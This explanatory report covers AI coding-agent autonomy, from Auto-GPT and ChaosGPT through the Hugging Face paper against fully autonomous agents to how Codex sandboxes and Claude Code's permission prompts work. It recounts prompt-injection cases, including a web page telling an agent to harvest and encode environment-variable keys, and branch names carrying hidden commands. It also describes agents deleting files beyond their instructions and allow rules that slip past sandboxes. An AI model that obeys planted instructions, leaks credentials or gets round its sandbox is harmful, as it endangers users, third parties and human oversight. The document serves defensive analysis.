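In a loop, a mistake can affect many later steps before anyone notices. If the model decides at step 2 that matching names mean matching files, every later deletion is based on that error. Auto-GPT also saved its results and put them into later messages, so a malicious instruction on a web page might influence the agent many steps after it opened the page. The loop is also the source of the costs and of some of the harm an agent can do through online accounts. O'Dell's restaurant booking did not require access to local files.

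Requiring the user's approval is a separate choice from running an agent in a loop or on the user's computer. Auto-GPT in its default mode ran in a loop on the user's computer, yet its user could refuse any deletion. Pandora's user supposedly kept control by starting each exchange, but could not refuse individual deletions.

### What became of the project

The company behind AutoGPT raised $12 million in October 2023 and now works on a different product. AutoGPT's developers no longer support the original agent, now called AutoGPT Classic. They describe it as an experiment that has finished its first phase of research and direct users to the AutoGPT Platform.

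The platform offers businesses what AutoGPT calls a "team of AI experts" for research, content, sales and operations. Customers can work with an agent directly or let another agent, named Otto, coordinate the work. They connect the agents to services such as Gmail and Slack, review the work and set up routines for recurring jobs. They can run the platform on the company's servers or on their own machines, and one add-on runs code in a sandbox.

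Some features address complaints from 2023, while others let the agents do more on their own. According to AutoGPT's *What's New*, the platform gained a dry-run mode in March 2026, and by October Otto paused when it reached a usage limit. Between those two changes, the company let users schedule agents to start automatically and had its AutoPilot assistant save its own methods for later jobs, according to AutoGPT's *Smarter Automation, Fresher Design, Open for Business* (2026).

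### The 2023 debate and how it turned out

Many LessWrong members thought it reckless to give the public an agent with a continuous mode, and ChaosGPT made them angrier. One wanted ChaosGPT's author prosecuted. Another replied that the law probably covered this already. They argued that someone who rolls a boulder down a hill is liable for endangering people even if it hits nobody, and that the same should apply to dangerous software. Others thought nobody could realistically stop everyone on the internet from trying such things.

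Calling the Auto-GPT of 2023 "reckless" now looks too strong, because its users mostly reported wasted money and abandoned tasks. The worry about letting people switch off the checks has held up better. In most of the GPT-5.6 file deletions of 2026, users were still running a far more capable agent without the sandbox it offered.

Other commenters were unimpressed. One called Auto-GPT a far worse version of OpenAI's plugins, because GPT-4 could not reliably turn a request into the right calls to other programs. Another argued that if GPT-4 could act competently in the world, even a crude loop should have revealed it, so Auto-GPT's failure was evidence against the whole approach. A third, who had spent a long time getting ChatGPT to run games of *Dungeons & Dragons*, disagreed because small changes in how a program summarised earlier events had made a large difference to the results.

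Auto-GPT was as unimpressive as its critics said, but they were wrong about its design. The loop outlasted OpenAI's original plugins and became the basis of Codex and other coding agents. In October 2026, four agents using Google's Gemini 4 Argon model defeated the Ender Dragon, the final opponent in the game *Minecraft*, without human help. *Four AI Agents Have Slain Minecraft's Ender Dragon* (Hawking, 2026) reports that they wrote 2,783 programs in just over a day and used about $520 of computing, or 19 cents per program. The programs ran in a sandboxed game world, so a bad one could ruin the agents' progress but not anyone's files.

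Claude Code also asks by default before it writes a file or runs a command, much as Auto-GPT did. Users can skip the prompts with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` setting, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduces an automated reviewer as a safer alternative for long tasks. Etzioni's concern about bills still applies. GitHub warns that when its Copilot agent runs in autopilot mode, it uses up paid requests without the user starting each step.

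Some people on LessWrong saw an advantage in Auto-GPT's weakness. They expected weak agents to cause a frightening but survivable accident, such as breaking into a cluster of supercomputers, and thought this might push governments to act before anyone built a dangerous agent. OpenAI could end such an incident by cutting off the agent's access to GPT-4, but no company could cut off an agent built on an open-source model in this way.

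The warning came in a milder form than they had imagined, through many small annoyances rather than a disaster that alarmed governments. Within weeks of its release, Auto-GPT had shown ordinary users an agent that exceeded its instructions, ran up costs and lost track of its task without supervision. Developers of later agents benefited from several years' notice of these problems and built approval settings, sandboxes and spending limits to address them. The off switch has also become less dependable, because AutoGPT's platform now connects to Ollama, a program that runs open-source models on the user's computer. No model provider can shut down an agent that works this way.

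## The proposal not to build agents that write and run code without human constraint

Auto-GPT's developers marked continuous mode with a skull and let users decide whether to run it. In February 2025, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh, Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that developers should not build the most autonomous agents at all. The four were researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and publishes software for building agents. By "fully autonomous" they mean able to write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints". They want developers to keep the useful functions of less autonomous agents.

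### Five levels

The paper sorts agents by how much of a program's behaviour the model controls. It adapts a table from Hugging Face's *What are agents?*, a guide for programmers. The code samples below come from the guide, and the last column applies each level to the nearly full disk.

| Level | What the model controls | Code sample | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the program's flow | `process_llm_output(llm_response)` | The program measures the folders and the model rewrites the results as a readable summary |
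| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | `if llm_decision(): path_a() else: path_b()` | The model chooses between showing advice and opening the storage settings |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and on what | `run_function(llm_chosen_tool, llm_chosen_args)` | The model picks "measure folder" from a list and fills in the folder's name |
| Multi-step agent | Whether to continue, and with which step | `while llm_should_continue(): execute_next_step()` | The model keeps choosing functions from the list until enough space is free |
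| Fully autonomous agent | What functions exist | `def custom_tool(args): ...` | The model writes a program to find and delete files, then runs it |

At the first four levels, a programmer has written every function that the model can call. A multi-step agent may call these functions in an unexpected order, but it is limited to them. An agent at the fifth level can also write new functions.

### The argument and its support

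The argument has three premises:

1. The more control people give up to an agent, the greater the risk to people.
2. People give up the most control to an agent that writes and runs its own code.
3. The extra benefits of that last step do not justify the extra risk.

For the first premise, Mitchell and colleagues consider how 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, are affected as an agent's level of autonomy rises. People can easily check a simple processor's output for factual mistakes. In a multi-step agent, one mistake feeds into the next and the errors become harder to find. Steps that look safe individually may also do harm together. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) adds that autonomy changes the kind of risk as well as its size, because some faults build up inside the agent over many steps instead of arriving in one malicious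 message.

The argument for the second premise is about security. Developers of agents at the first four levels control the code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that creates new code could open a breach its developers did not foresee.

To support the third premise, the paper weighs benefits against risks at each level of autonomy and finds "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, but many foreseeable harms. It also describes a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the warning systems and found the mistake.

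### Whether risk always rises with autonomy

The paper's appendix lists efficiency, relevance, sustainability and resemblance to humans as values for which the risk may or may not rise. These exceptions do little to weaken the argument, because the appendix shows the risk rising for safety, security and privacy, which matter most on a personal computer.

A bigger difficulty is that two agents usually differ in more than their autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that can use only a calculator but runs in the background all day without supervision. It is highly autonomous but can hardly hurt anyone. Pandora, the 2023 plugin that ran whatever command ChatGPT sent it, waited for the user's message each time but could still have wiped a folder. The first premise holds when everything else stays the same. For example, if someone gives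 Auto-GPT access to the home folder and then turns off its approval prompts, the risk goes up. But we can't use the premise to work out which of two different agents is more dangerous.

Human involvement can also make results worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people's biases and errors can add to the risk, and that people tend to trust AI systems too much. Feng and colleagues think a person could spoil the result by intervening when the information is too complex for them to follow.

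The missile story fits the five levels badly. The computers that raised the alarm wrote no code and chose no actions, which puts them at the bottom of the scale. The alarm was so dangerous because it could have led to an irreversible response. The story is a good reason to keep a person in charge of irreversible actions at every level, but it has little bearing on a program that a model runs in an isolated container.

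### Writing code, or having no limits

The paper's table puts any agent that writes and runs new code at the top, while its definition of full autonomy covers only those that do so beyond predefined constraints. Hugging Face's own open-source library, described in *smolagents*, includes a `CodeAgent` that writes each action as code, which developers can run in a sandbox. According to the *smolagents documentation*, this code can import additional modules only if the developer has authorised them. An agent built this way is at the top of the table but does not meet the definition.

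One reader posted a critique written by Google's Gemini on the paper's public comment page. Its related objection is that "beyond predefined constraints" is vague, because all software operates within some constraints. The objection is fair, since even Claude Code with its prompts turned off is limited by the operating system's rules about which files the user may change.

A second problem with the table is that its levels overlap. If a programmer gives a model just one function, called "run this command", the model is at the tool-call level, since it only chooses a function and fills in the details. But that command can run any program. Pandora was this kind of system, so it belonged on both the third level and the fifth.

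Letting an agent write code still removes one kind of protection. KAYAK could list everything its plugin would do. Nobody can make such a list for an agent that writes programs, and if particular commands are blocked, the agent can use others that do the same thing. The developer has to limit the program's effects instead, by controlling which files and network addresses it can reach. If those limits hold, a code-writing agent may be safer than a simpler one with a dangerous function. In an example from Mitchell and colleagues, an agent connected to a bank account so that it can buy things could also empty the account without writing any code.

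The authors doubt that such limits will always hold, since an agent might design a process that gets around them. A commenter on the January 2026 forum post *--dangerously-skip-permissions* shares this worry, writing that coding agents were already nearly as good as human experts at finding security flaws. For that reason, the commenter would not trust even a virtual machine on a computer that someone depends on. This is a reason to use stronger barriers, such as a separate computer, and to keep valuable things away from the agent. The concern applies to any capable agent that can run commands, including one on the table's third level.

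### Sorting agents by what the user does

Feng and colleagues also have a scale of five levels, but they sort agents by the user's role. Applied to the full disk, the levels are:

1. **Operator.** The user plans the clean-up and asks the agent for help along the way, such as finding the largest folder.
2. **Collaborator.** The two share the planning and the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
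3. **Consultant.** The agent plans and does the work, but asks the user for information and preferences, such as which folders matter.
4. **Approver.** The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
5. **Observer.** The user can read a log of the agent's actions and press an emergency stop, but has no other control.

On this view, developers choose how much autonomy to give an agent, and that choice is separate from how capable the model is. A developer might require a very capable agent to ask before every action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple task.

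A code-writing agent that works in a sandbox and never asks the user anything is at the top of Mitchell's table, but it does not meet her definition because it has predefined constraints. On Feng's scale, it is at the observer level if the user can only watch it or shut it down. Feng and colleagues expect the risks of observer-level agents to outweigh the benefits in most cases, but think careful development may be justified when the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world. Mitchell and Feng therefore disagree less about this agent than its positions on their scales suggest.

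| Agent | Place on Mitchell's scale | User's role on Feng's scale | What could happen to `old-laptop` |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calculator agent that runs unattended | Multi-step agent | Observer | Nothing |
| Auto-GPT with shell commands on and one approval per step | Writes and runs code | Approver | The agent can delete it if the user types `y` |
| A code-writing agent in a sandbox that contains only a copy of the folder, with no prompts | Writes and runs code, within set limits | Observer | The agent can damage only the copy |
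| Claude Code in the user's own account, with no prompts or sandbox | Writes and runs code | Close to observer, though the user can interrupt | The agent can delete it at any step |

Neither scale clearly separates the last two agents, although the difference between them matters most to someone with photographs in the folder. A user needs to know what an agent can access as well as how often it asks for permission.

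### How to count the benefits

The paper's appendix lists benefits of fully autonomous agents, including complete automation of complex processes and possible breakthroughs on environmental problems. "No clear benefit" must therefore mean that these gains do not clearly outweigh the harms. The authors present this judgement in coloured tables that include no measured accident rates or hours saved.

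It is useful to compare an agent that writes its own code with the next safest way of doing the same job. A Hugging Face guide gives the example of a surfing-trip website. If customers only want to search for information or contact the sales team, a programmer can write both paths in advance and the site needs no agent. But a customer who has forgotten their passport and may arrive two days late might ask whether they can still surf on Tuesday with cancellation insurance. For this request, the guide recommends a multi-step agent with tools for weather, distances and staff schedules. Even here the agent doesn't need to write its own code, which supports Mitchell and colleagues' proposal.

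The guide also explains that code is useful because a model can combine several operations in one program, save a result for later and express almost anything a computer can do. All of these advantages are available inside a sandbox, so they are reasons to let a model write code but not to remove the limits on it.

In *claude code is my computer*, software developer Peter Steinberger describes running Claude Code on his own Mac for two months in 2025 with every permission prompt turned off. He reports that it saved him an hour a day and caused no accidents. It converted about 40 blog posts to a new format in 20 minutes, though it could have done this with access to a single project folder. It also set up a new Mac from his backup disk in under an hour, which required access to most of the machine, so only this second kind of job counts as a benefit of going without a sandbox.

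Two months without an accident is encouraging but weak evidence. If the chance of an accident were 1 in 100 each day, a user would have a 55% chance of avoiding one for 60 days, but could expect three or four a year. If each one took 20 hours to repair, repairs would take an average of 12 minutes a day, much less than the hour saved. Steinberger kept hourly backups and a separate copy of his disk, so he may well have saved time overall, but this calculation covers only his own time.

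*--dangerously-skip-permissions* warns against relying on a comparison of agents' benefits and risks, because the benefits are easy to measure and the risks are invisible until something goes wrong. It proposes first setting hard limits on the possible damage, then getting as much work as possible out of the agent within those limits. That seems right for losses that can't be restored from a backup.

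### Replies and alternatives

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, agree with the proposal but define a fully autonomous system differently, as one that develops its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. Steinberger's unrestricted agent was not fully autonomous by this definition, because he gave it its tasks. ChaosGPT was not either, because a person gave it its murderous goals. Someone could therefore accept their whole argument and still run Claude Code without permission prompts.

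Adewumi and colleagues also answer several defences of full autonomy. One is that people are a bottleneck and removing them would speed up progress. They reply that this would leave people without a meaningful contribution and take away their own autonomy. That reply is somewhat persuasive for a whole society, but not very persuasive for a programmer who wants an agent to run tests overnight. Another defence, based on Kant's account of autonomy, is that a truly autonomous agent would have to be ethical. They answer that humans are supposedly autonomous and often behave badly.

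Mitchell and colleagues discuss the hope that artificial general intelligence, which might need full autonomy, could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. They argue that people should still keep some control over it. These defences of full autonomy are mostly about far more capable systems, and a person can reject all of them and still want a code-writing agent on a laptop.

Other researchers have proposed rules for autonomous agents instead of a ban. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) would limit how many steps in a row an agent may take by itself. The proposal assumes that developers know every possible action beforehand and have excluded the harmful ones. This works for an agent with a fixed list of functions but not for one that writes code, because a single step can contain a whole program.

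Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a new tool. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses their five levels of autonomy to judge risk inside companies.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a method from the oil company ExxonMobil. Reviewers first rate what an agent is able to do, then choose a level of permission, lowering it if necessary until the risk is acceptable. If even the lowest level is too risky, the company should redesign the system before using it. At the middle level, an agent may act without approval only if someone can reverse the action or there is another way to limit the damage. A coding agent that saves its changes in version control can qualify,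 but one that sends commands to a chemical plant cannot. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, would choose the level for each task based on how well someone can verify the result.

Two of the proposal's authors have since questioned how much human oversight can achieve. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who supervise agents for long periods lose the skill and attention the job requires, apart from the evidence that they miss dangerous commands. They also describe a possible vicious circle in which tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and models trained on those approvals learn to write plans that are easy to skim. Some of the evidence is indirect, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Their remedies include deciding in advance what an agent may do without asking, grouping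 related changes for one review, and planting known errors to test whether the reviewer is still paying attention.

These remedies would work well with a sandbox, where the user sets the limits while fresh and then answers fewer prompts. The 2025 paper emphasized more the user's ability to say no while the agent is running, which is less reliable if supervising agents weakens it.

### "It is my computer"

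A ban on building such agents would also take a choice away from the people who want to use them. The case for letting them choose is that adults may take risks with their own property. The computer and its files belong to the user, who has read the warning and bears the loss if the agent deletes everything. Steinberger knew that a bad command could wipe his Mac, prepared for it and decided that the time saved was worth the risk. *--dangerously-skip-permissions* argues that most people should be more careful, but it also accepts this choice if the user makes it explicitly.

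The argument is convincing as long as the owner bears the whole loss. A family may share one computer and even one account, and one person's consent doesn't cover a partner's photographs. Separate accounts help. *Dangerously Skip Permissions*, a Substack post, describes a setup that also skips the prompts but gives Claude its own account, which can change files only in its own folders and shared ones. That would protect a partner's private folders. But the account also has keys to the cloud servers that run the author's projects, so a mistake could still do damage there.

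An employee may own a laptop but not the client records on it, and cannot accept a risk to those records on the clients' behalf. The employer can decide what risks to take with its own property. Zheng and colleagues recommend giving an agent no more freedom than the organisation is prepared to take responsibility for. Who is legally liable for an accident is a separate question.

Almost every personal computer also contains messages from other people. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent with access to someone's phone conversations and social media could publish intimate details without the consent of the people involved. Friends who wrote in confidence never agreed to that risk, and the owner's backups would not make the details private again.

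An agent can also harm strangers. Willison got a lot of useful work done with Claude Code's permission prompts off, yet tells people never to run it that way, because of prompt injection. One of his examples is a web page containing a request for debugging help, with instructions for the agent to search the computer's environment variables, settings in which programmers often keep access keys, and encode what it finds. An attacker with those keys could get into other people's systems. Mitchell and colleagues warn that attackers could also hijack agents to carry out automated attacks on a large scale.

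These objections don't justify a ban on every agent that writes and runs code. Someone who uses one on a spare computer, with no network connection, no saved passwords and nobody else's files, puts only their own property at risk. Steinberger's Mac wasn't isolated like this. Claude Code used it to publish software and send changes to shared projects, so Claude Code's mistakes could also affect anyone who installed that software.

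## OpenAI's Codex: limits enforced by the operating system

Codex, which OpenAI released in April 2025, runs on the user's own computer and works in their real project folders. OpenAI relies on the operating system to restrict the commands Codex runs there. Since July 2026, Codex has also been part of ChatGPT's desktop app, where the same controls apply.

### What Codex can reach and when it must ask

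Codex has two separate settings. The sandbox mode determines what its commands can technically reach, and the approval policy determines when it must stop and ask the user. There are three sandbox modes:

- `read-only` lets Codex look at files. It needs approval to edit them or run commands.
- `workspace-write` lets Codex read files almost anywhere on the computer but change them only in the workspace, which is the folder where the user started it plus temporary folders such as `/tmp`. Commands have no network access unless the user turns it on.
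- `danger-full-access` removes the limits on both files and network.

Under the approval policy `on-request`, Codex works inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond it. Under `never`, it doesn't ask. A third policy, `granular`, lets some kinds of approval request reach the user and automatically refuses the others.

Until August 2026, users could also choose `untrusted`, a policy under which Codex ran only commands known to read data harmlessly and asked before doing anything that might make a change. Crosley (2026) reports in *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* that OpenAI removed this policy in version 0.149.0. Crosley found that the new version won't start if an old settings file still contains `untrusted`. OpenAI's documentation still listed the policy five days after the company removed it.

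| Sandbox mode | With `on-request` | With `never` |
|---|---|---|
| `read-only` | Codex answers questions and asks before any edit or command. This suits a first look at an unfamiliar project. | Codex can only read. This suits an automatic job that reports on code. |
| `workspace-write` | Codex edits files and runs commands in the workspace, and asks before it goes outside or uses the network. This is the standard choice for everyday work. | The limits are the same, but a command that would cross them fails. This suits jobs that run unattended. |
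| `danger-full-access` | Few prompts remain, because Codex has no boundary left to cross. | Codex has no limits and shows no prompts. OpenAI advises against this except inside a container that supplies its own limits. |

Crosley points out that the change removed the option to give Codex full access but make it ask before each risky command. OpenAI has also dropped the `--full-auto` shortcut. According to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026), the shortcut kept the `workspace-write` sandbox despite its name and only turned off the prompts.

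Codex recommends `workspace-write` with `on-request` when a user starts it in a folder under version control. It recommends `read-only` in any other folder, which makes sense because the user has no saved versions to go back to. The desktop app calls the standard combination "Ask for approval". It also offers "Approve for me", in which an automated reviewer answers the requests, and "Full access". Each of these two options appears in the menu only after the user enables it in the app's settings, according to OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide.

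### How each operating system enforces the limits

Codex has the operating system start each command with fewer permissions than the user has. Any program the command starts inherits the same limits, so a test runner or a package installer cannot escape them by launching another program.

On a Mac, Codex uses Seatbelt, a sandbox built into macOS. Codex generates a profile for the chosen mode and runs the command under it. On Linux, Codex uses bubblewrap, which gives a program a restricted view of the disk, and seccomp, which limits the requests a program can make to the core of the operating system.

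Windows had no ready-made equivalent. Wiesen describes several options that OpenAI rejected, including Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual desktop with strong isolation. Codex has to work on the user's actual files with the user's actual tools, and the Home edition of Windows doesn't include that feature. OpenAI instead created an extra identity for the sandbox and gave it permission to change the workspace. Before a sandboxed command can change a file, it has to pass two checks:

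1. Does the account running the command have permission to change this file?
2. Does the sandbox's identity, or one of a few general groups, have permission too?

Deleting `old-laptop` from inside a project folder would pass the first check and fail the second. The general groups include "Everyone", so the sandbox cannot fully protect a folder that Windows lets everyone change. Codex warns users when it finds such folders.

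The network was harder to control. Wiesen's first version changed the settings that most programs check before they connect, so that their traffic went to a dead address. A program could ignore those settings, so Wiesen calls this protection "advisory". The current version runs commands as a separate Windows user whose outgoing connections the firewall blocks. An administrator has to approve the setup, and OpenAI's *Windows* says that where an employer's policy prevents this, users can fall back on a sandbox with weaker network isolation.

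### Why the limits hold when the model is wrong

The operating system checks which file a program is trying to change, regardless of the reason. The sandbox therefore blocks `rm`, `find ~/old-laptop -delete` and a Python script that does the same job, because they all make the same forbidden request. It blocks them whether the model has confused two folders or followed an instruction that a stranger planted in a web page.

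However, the model can still request permission to run a command outside the sandbox. If a prompt injection has manipulated the model, the request may include a convincing reason, and the sandbox then protects the user only if they refuse. The model cannot make such requests when the approval policy is set to `never`.

The limits also depend on Codex setting them up correctly. Vaughan reports that before version 0.150.0, Codex on Linux and Windows allowed access to a path when it could not work out whether the rules permitted it. It now blocks access in that case. According to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI fixed a fault in November 2026 that caused child threads, the separate conversations that Codex starts for parts of a job, to lose their sandbox restrictions. The sandbox is still useful, but these faults are a good reason to keep backups as well.

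Some of what Codex does is outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, the limits cover commands on the user's machine, while MCP servers, connected apps and browser control have separate controls. OpenAI always requires approval for an app or MCP action that the tool's developer has labelled destructive, but this helps only if the developer labels actions honestly.

### The network and the protected folders

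Because Codex can read almost any file by default, it relies largely on the network block to protect secrets. A malicious program hidden in a project could read the user's login keys but could not send them anywhere. File contents can still reach OpenAI, because the model receives whatever a command prints. To prevent that, users can stop Codex from reading particular places, such as `~/.ssh`, where programmers usually keep login keys.

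Web search works separately. By default, Codex gets its results from an index that OpenAI maintains and doesn't fetch live pages. This makes it harder for an attacker to reach the model with a new prompt injection, but OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted. With full access, Codex searches the live web by default.

The `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders stay read-only even inside the workspace. The `.git` folder stores the project's saved versions, along with scripts that Git, the version-control program, can run automatically. An agent that could change this folder might destroy the history that the user needs to undo mistakes, or plant a script that runs later without any sandbox. The `.codex` folder can contain settings and rules for Codex itself, so an agent that could edit it might loosen its own limits. The drawback is that saving a new version of the project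 with `git commit` requires approval, because it changes `.git`.

### One session, step by step

Suppose someone keeps a recipe program they wrote in JavaScript under version control in `~/projects/recipes`. They start Codex in that folder and ask it to fix the feature that imports recipes from spreadsheets. The folder also contains `notes.txt`, a page of ideas that they never added to version control. Codex runs the tests, installs a package that reads spreadsheet files, deletes `notes.txt` because it looks like a leftover, and tries to save a report in the user's `Documents` folder.

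| Step | Standard settings | `read-only`, `on-request` | `workspace-write`, `never` | Full access, `never` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `npm test` | Runs | Prompt | Runs | Runs |
| `npm install csv-parse` | Prompt | Prompt | Blocked | Runs |
| `rm notes.txt` | Runs | Prompt | Runs | Runs |
| Write `~/Documents/report.csv` | Prompt | Prompt | Blocked | Runs |

With the standard settings, the tests run immediately. They can read files elsewhere on the computer but cannot change those files or connect to the internet. A test that contacts a real website would fail until the user allowed the connection.

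The installation triggers a prompt because npm, JavaScript's package manager, has to download the package. An npm package can include a script that runs during installation, so a user who approves the download may also be approving a stranger's program. If the user lets the command run outside the sandbox, that script gets the user's full permissions.

Codex deletes `notes.txt` without prompting the user. The file is in the workspace and OpenAI's definition of write access includes deleting, so the sandbox allows the deletion. Version control has no copy of the file. The old `untrusted` policy would have triggered a prompt. A user who still wants one can choose `read-only`, which also means a prompt for every edit. They can also mark the whole project as untrusted, a separate setting that OpenAI has kept. Crosley reports that Codex then asks for approval before every command unless a rule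 allows it. Either choice brings back the approval fatigue that the sandbox is supposed to reduce.

Codex prompts the user before saving the report because `Documents` is outside the workspace. If the user refuses, Codex can save the report in the project folder instead. The user is therefore prompted about a harmless report but gets no warning before losing the notes. Codex's prompts depend on where a file is, and the sandbox has no information about whether anyone still needs it.

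### The files the agent may change

The choice of starting folder therefore matters. If the user starts Codex in `~/projects/recipes`, the photographs in `old-laptop` are outside the workspace. If they start it in the home folder and choose `workspace-write`, perhaps to free disk space, the photographs are inside the workspace, and the sandbox would let Codex delete them. Codex would normally recommend `read-only` there, because few people keep a home folder under version control, but the user can override this.

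An agent's changes can also take effect later, outside the sandbox. OpenAI warns about changes to scripts, build steps and files that run when a command line opens. For example, a misled model could add a line to the recipe program's build script. The line would be harmless while Codex ran it in the sandbox, but if the user built the program from an ordinary command line the next day, it would run with all of the user's permissions.

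OpenAI recommends that users save versions often, start each task with no unsaved changes and review Codex's changes. The user could have recovered `notes.txt` if they had added it to version control, and a comparison with the last saved version would show the new line in the build script. But somebody has to read the comparison, and a long session may change dozens of files.

### Whether the limits push people to full access

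A sandbox that interferes with work too often may leave users less safe, because they can turn it off. OpenAI's own staff raise this objection in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), where they write that the standard limits frustrate users and often make long background sessions impossible. Many of the blocked actions are routine, such as simple network requests.

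In a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720, or about one in 14, would have interrupted the user. At that rate, a task with 300 tool calls would produce about 22 prompts. The proportion varies with the job and the settings, but interruptions this frequent might lead someone who wants to leave Codex working overnight to choose full access.

Other users keep the sandbox but write rules that let commands bypass it. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside the sandbox. A Python program can delete files or open network connections, so this rule permits almost anything. One settings file always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with no sandbox and no prompts.

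The reply is that users can widen the boundary only where a job needs it. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company does this for its own staff. Employees cannot use full access or override that restriction. The company adds one folder, `~/development`, to the places where Codex may write. Codex can reach certain expected web addresses without asking, cannot reach others such as the text-sharing site pastebin.com, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. The automated reviewer handles requests to cross the boundary.

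OpenAI's rules also let a few commands run outside the sandbox without approval, such as one for viewing proposed changes on GitHub. These rules name specific read-only operations, so they are much narrower than a rule for `python`. Codex records users' requests, approval decisions and network activity so the security team can investigate when something looks wrong.

This is the company's own account, and it includes no accident rates. Still, OpenAI's decision to forbid its staff to use a mode that it offers to customers is significant. The arrangement also has a weakness, because a mistake in one project can damage all the others if an employee keeps every project in `~/development`.

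Someone at home can do something similar with a permission profile, a newer kind of setting that combines rules about files and websites. For the recipe program it might look like this:

```
default_permissions = "recipes"

[permissions.recipes]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.recipes.filesystem]
"~/Documents/reports" = "write"
"~/.npm" = "write"
"~/.ssh" = "deny"

[permissions.recipes.network]
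enabled = true

[permissions.recipes.network.domains]
"registry.npmjs.org" = "allow"
```

The profile keeps the usual workspace limits and prevents commands from reading the user's login keys. It also lets Codex save reports in one folder, download packages from npm's official site and use the folder where npm stores its downloads. The installation could now run inside the sandbox without a prompt. This is safer than approving it to run outside the sandbox, because a malicious installation script could not change the rest of the home folder or contact an attacker's own server.

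Giving the agent access to specific extra sites or folders answers the objection well when the user can predict which ones it will need. It works less well for open-ended jobs, where nobody knows this beforehand. OpenAI also cautions that allowing a website does not make it trustworthy, and an attacker may be able to publish a malicious package on npm.

Writing a profile also takes some skill. Profiles were still a test feature in OpenAI's mid-2026 documentation, and they don't combine with the older sandbox settings. On a personal computer, if any settings file that Codex loads contains a `sandbox_mode` line, Codex uses the older settings and ignores the profile. A user could then think Codex couldn't read `~/.ssh` when it could. A beginner would probably be safer with the standard settings and a few extra prompts.

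### Running the agent on someone else's computer

OpenAI also offers a hosted version, Codex cloud, which works on a copy of the project in an isolated container on OpenAI's servers. Each task has two phases. During setup, the container can use the network to install packages the user has specified. The agent then starts work, by default without internet access. Passwords and keys the user has supplied are available during setup, but OpenAI removes them before the agent starts.

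In the recipe session, the tests would run in the container, and the spreadsheet package could be part of the setup. `notes.txt` would be safe because the user never added it to version control, so the container's copy of the project wouldn't include it. Codex could not reach `Documents` either. The user would receive proposed changes and decide whether to apply them to the original project. Protecting the laptop's files would not depend on a prompt or local sandbox working correctly.

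The hosted version, however, needs a copy of the whole project on OpenAI's servers, which an employer or client may not permit. A local session also sends OpenAI whatever the model reads, but that may be only a few files. The hosted agent also can't use anything that exists only on the laptop. If the import feature fails on a spreadsheet that the user never added to version control, the agent can't test it until the user uploads the file.

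Hosting alone doesn't protect the user's online accounts. Security researchers found that an attacker could hide commands in the name of a branch, a parallel version of a project on GitHub. Codex cloud ran those commands while setting up a task, which could expose the user's GitHub login token. With that token, the attacker could have reached the user's code without access to the user's laptop. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by March 2026.

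Users can also run Codex in an isolated environment on their own machine. Docker's *Connect ChatGPT to a sandbox* explains how to connect the desktop app to a separate environment so that Codex works there instead of directly on the computer. OpenAI provides an example container with a firewall that allows connections only to listed addresses. It recommends the container only for projects the user trusts, because if Codex has full access inside it, a malicious project can steal anything stored there, including the user's Codex login.

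## Claude Code: approval by people and approval by a second model

Someone has to decide whether an agent may act outside its sandbox, and without a sandbox there are far more actions to decide on. Until August 2026, Claude Code's users normally made these decisions. Anthropic has since given most of them to a second model, after collecting a lot of evidence about how users were making them.

### How people answered the prompts

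Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When Claude presents a plan for a whole task and asks whether to go ahead, they reject it 39% of the time.

Most commands an agent proposes are harmless, so a user who studied every one would still approve nearly all of them. An approval rate of 97% therefore doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. The rejected plans don't prove that people read plans more carefully than commands, either. People may reject a plan because they would rather do the job another way, whereas a command such as `npm test` gives them little to disagree with.

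The steps people take to avoid the prompts are better evidence. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed any command starting with the name of a programming language, such as `python`, which permits almost as much. It doesn't specify whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written a rule, so the share of active users with a rule that let almost anything through could be nearly half or about a quarter.

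Other users switched the prompts off. A quarter of interactive sessions began in the mode that skips nearly all of them, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. The 62% figure is less alarming than it looks because it includes people who turned off prompts for just one harmless command.

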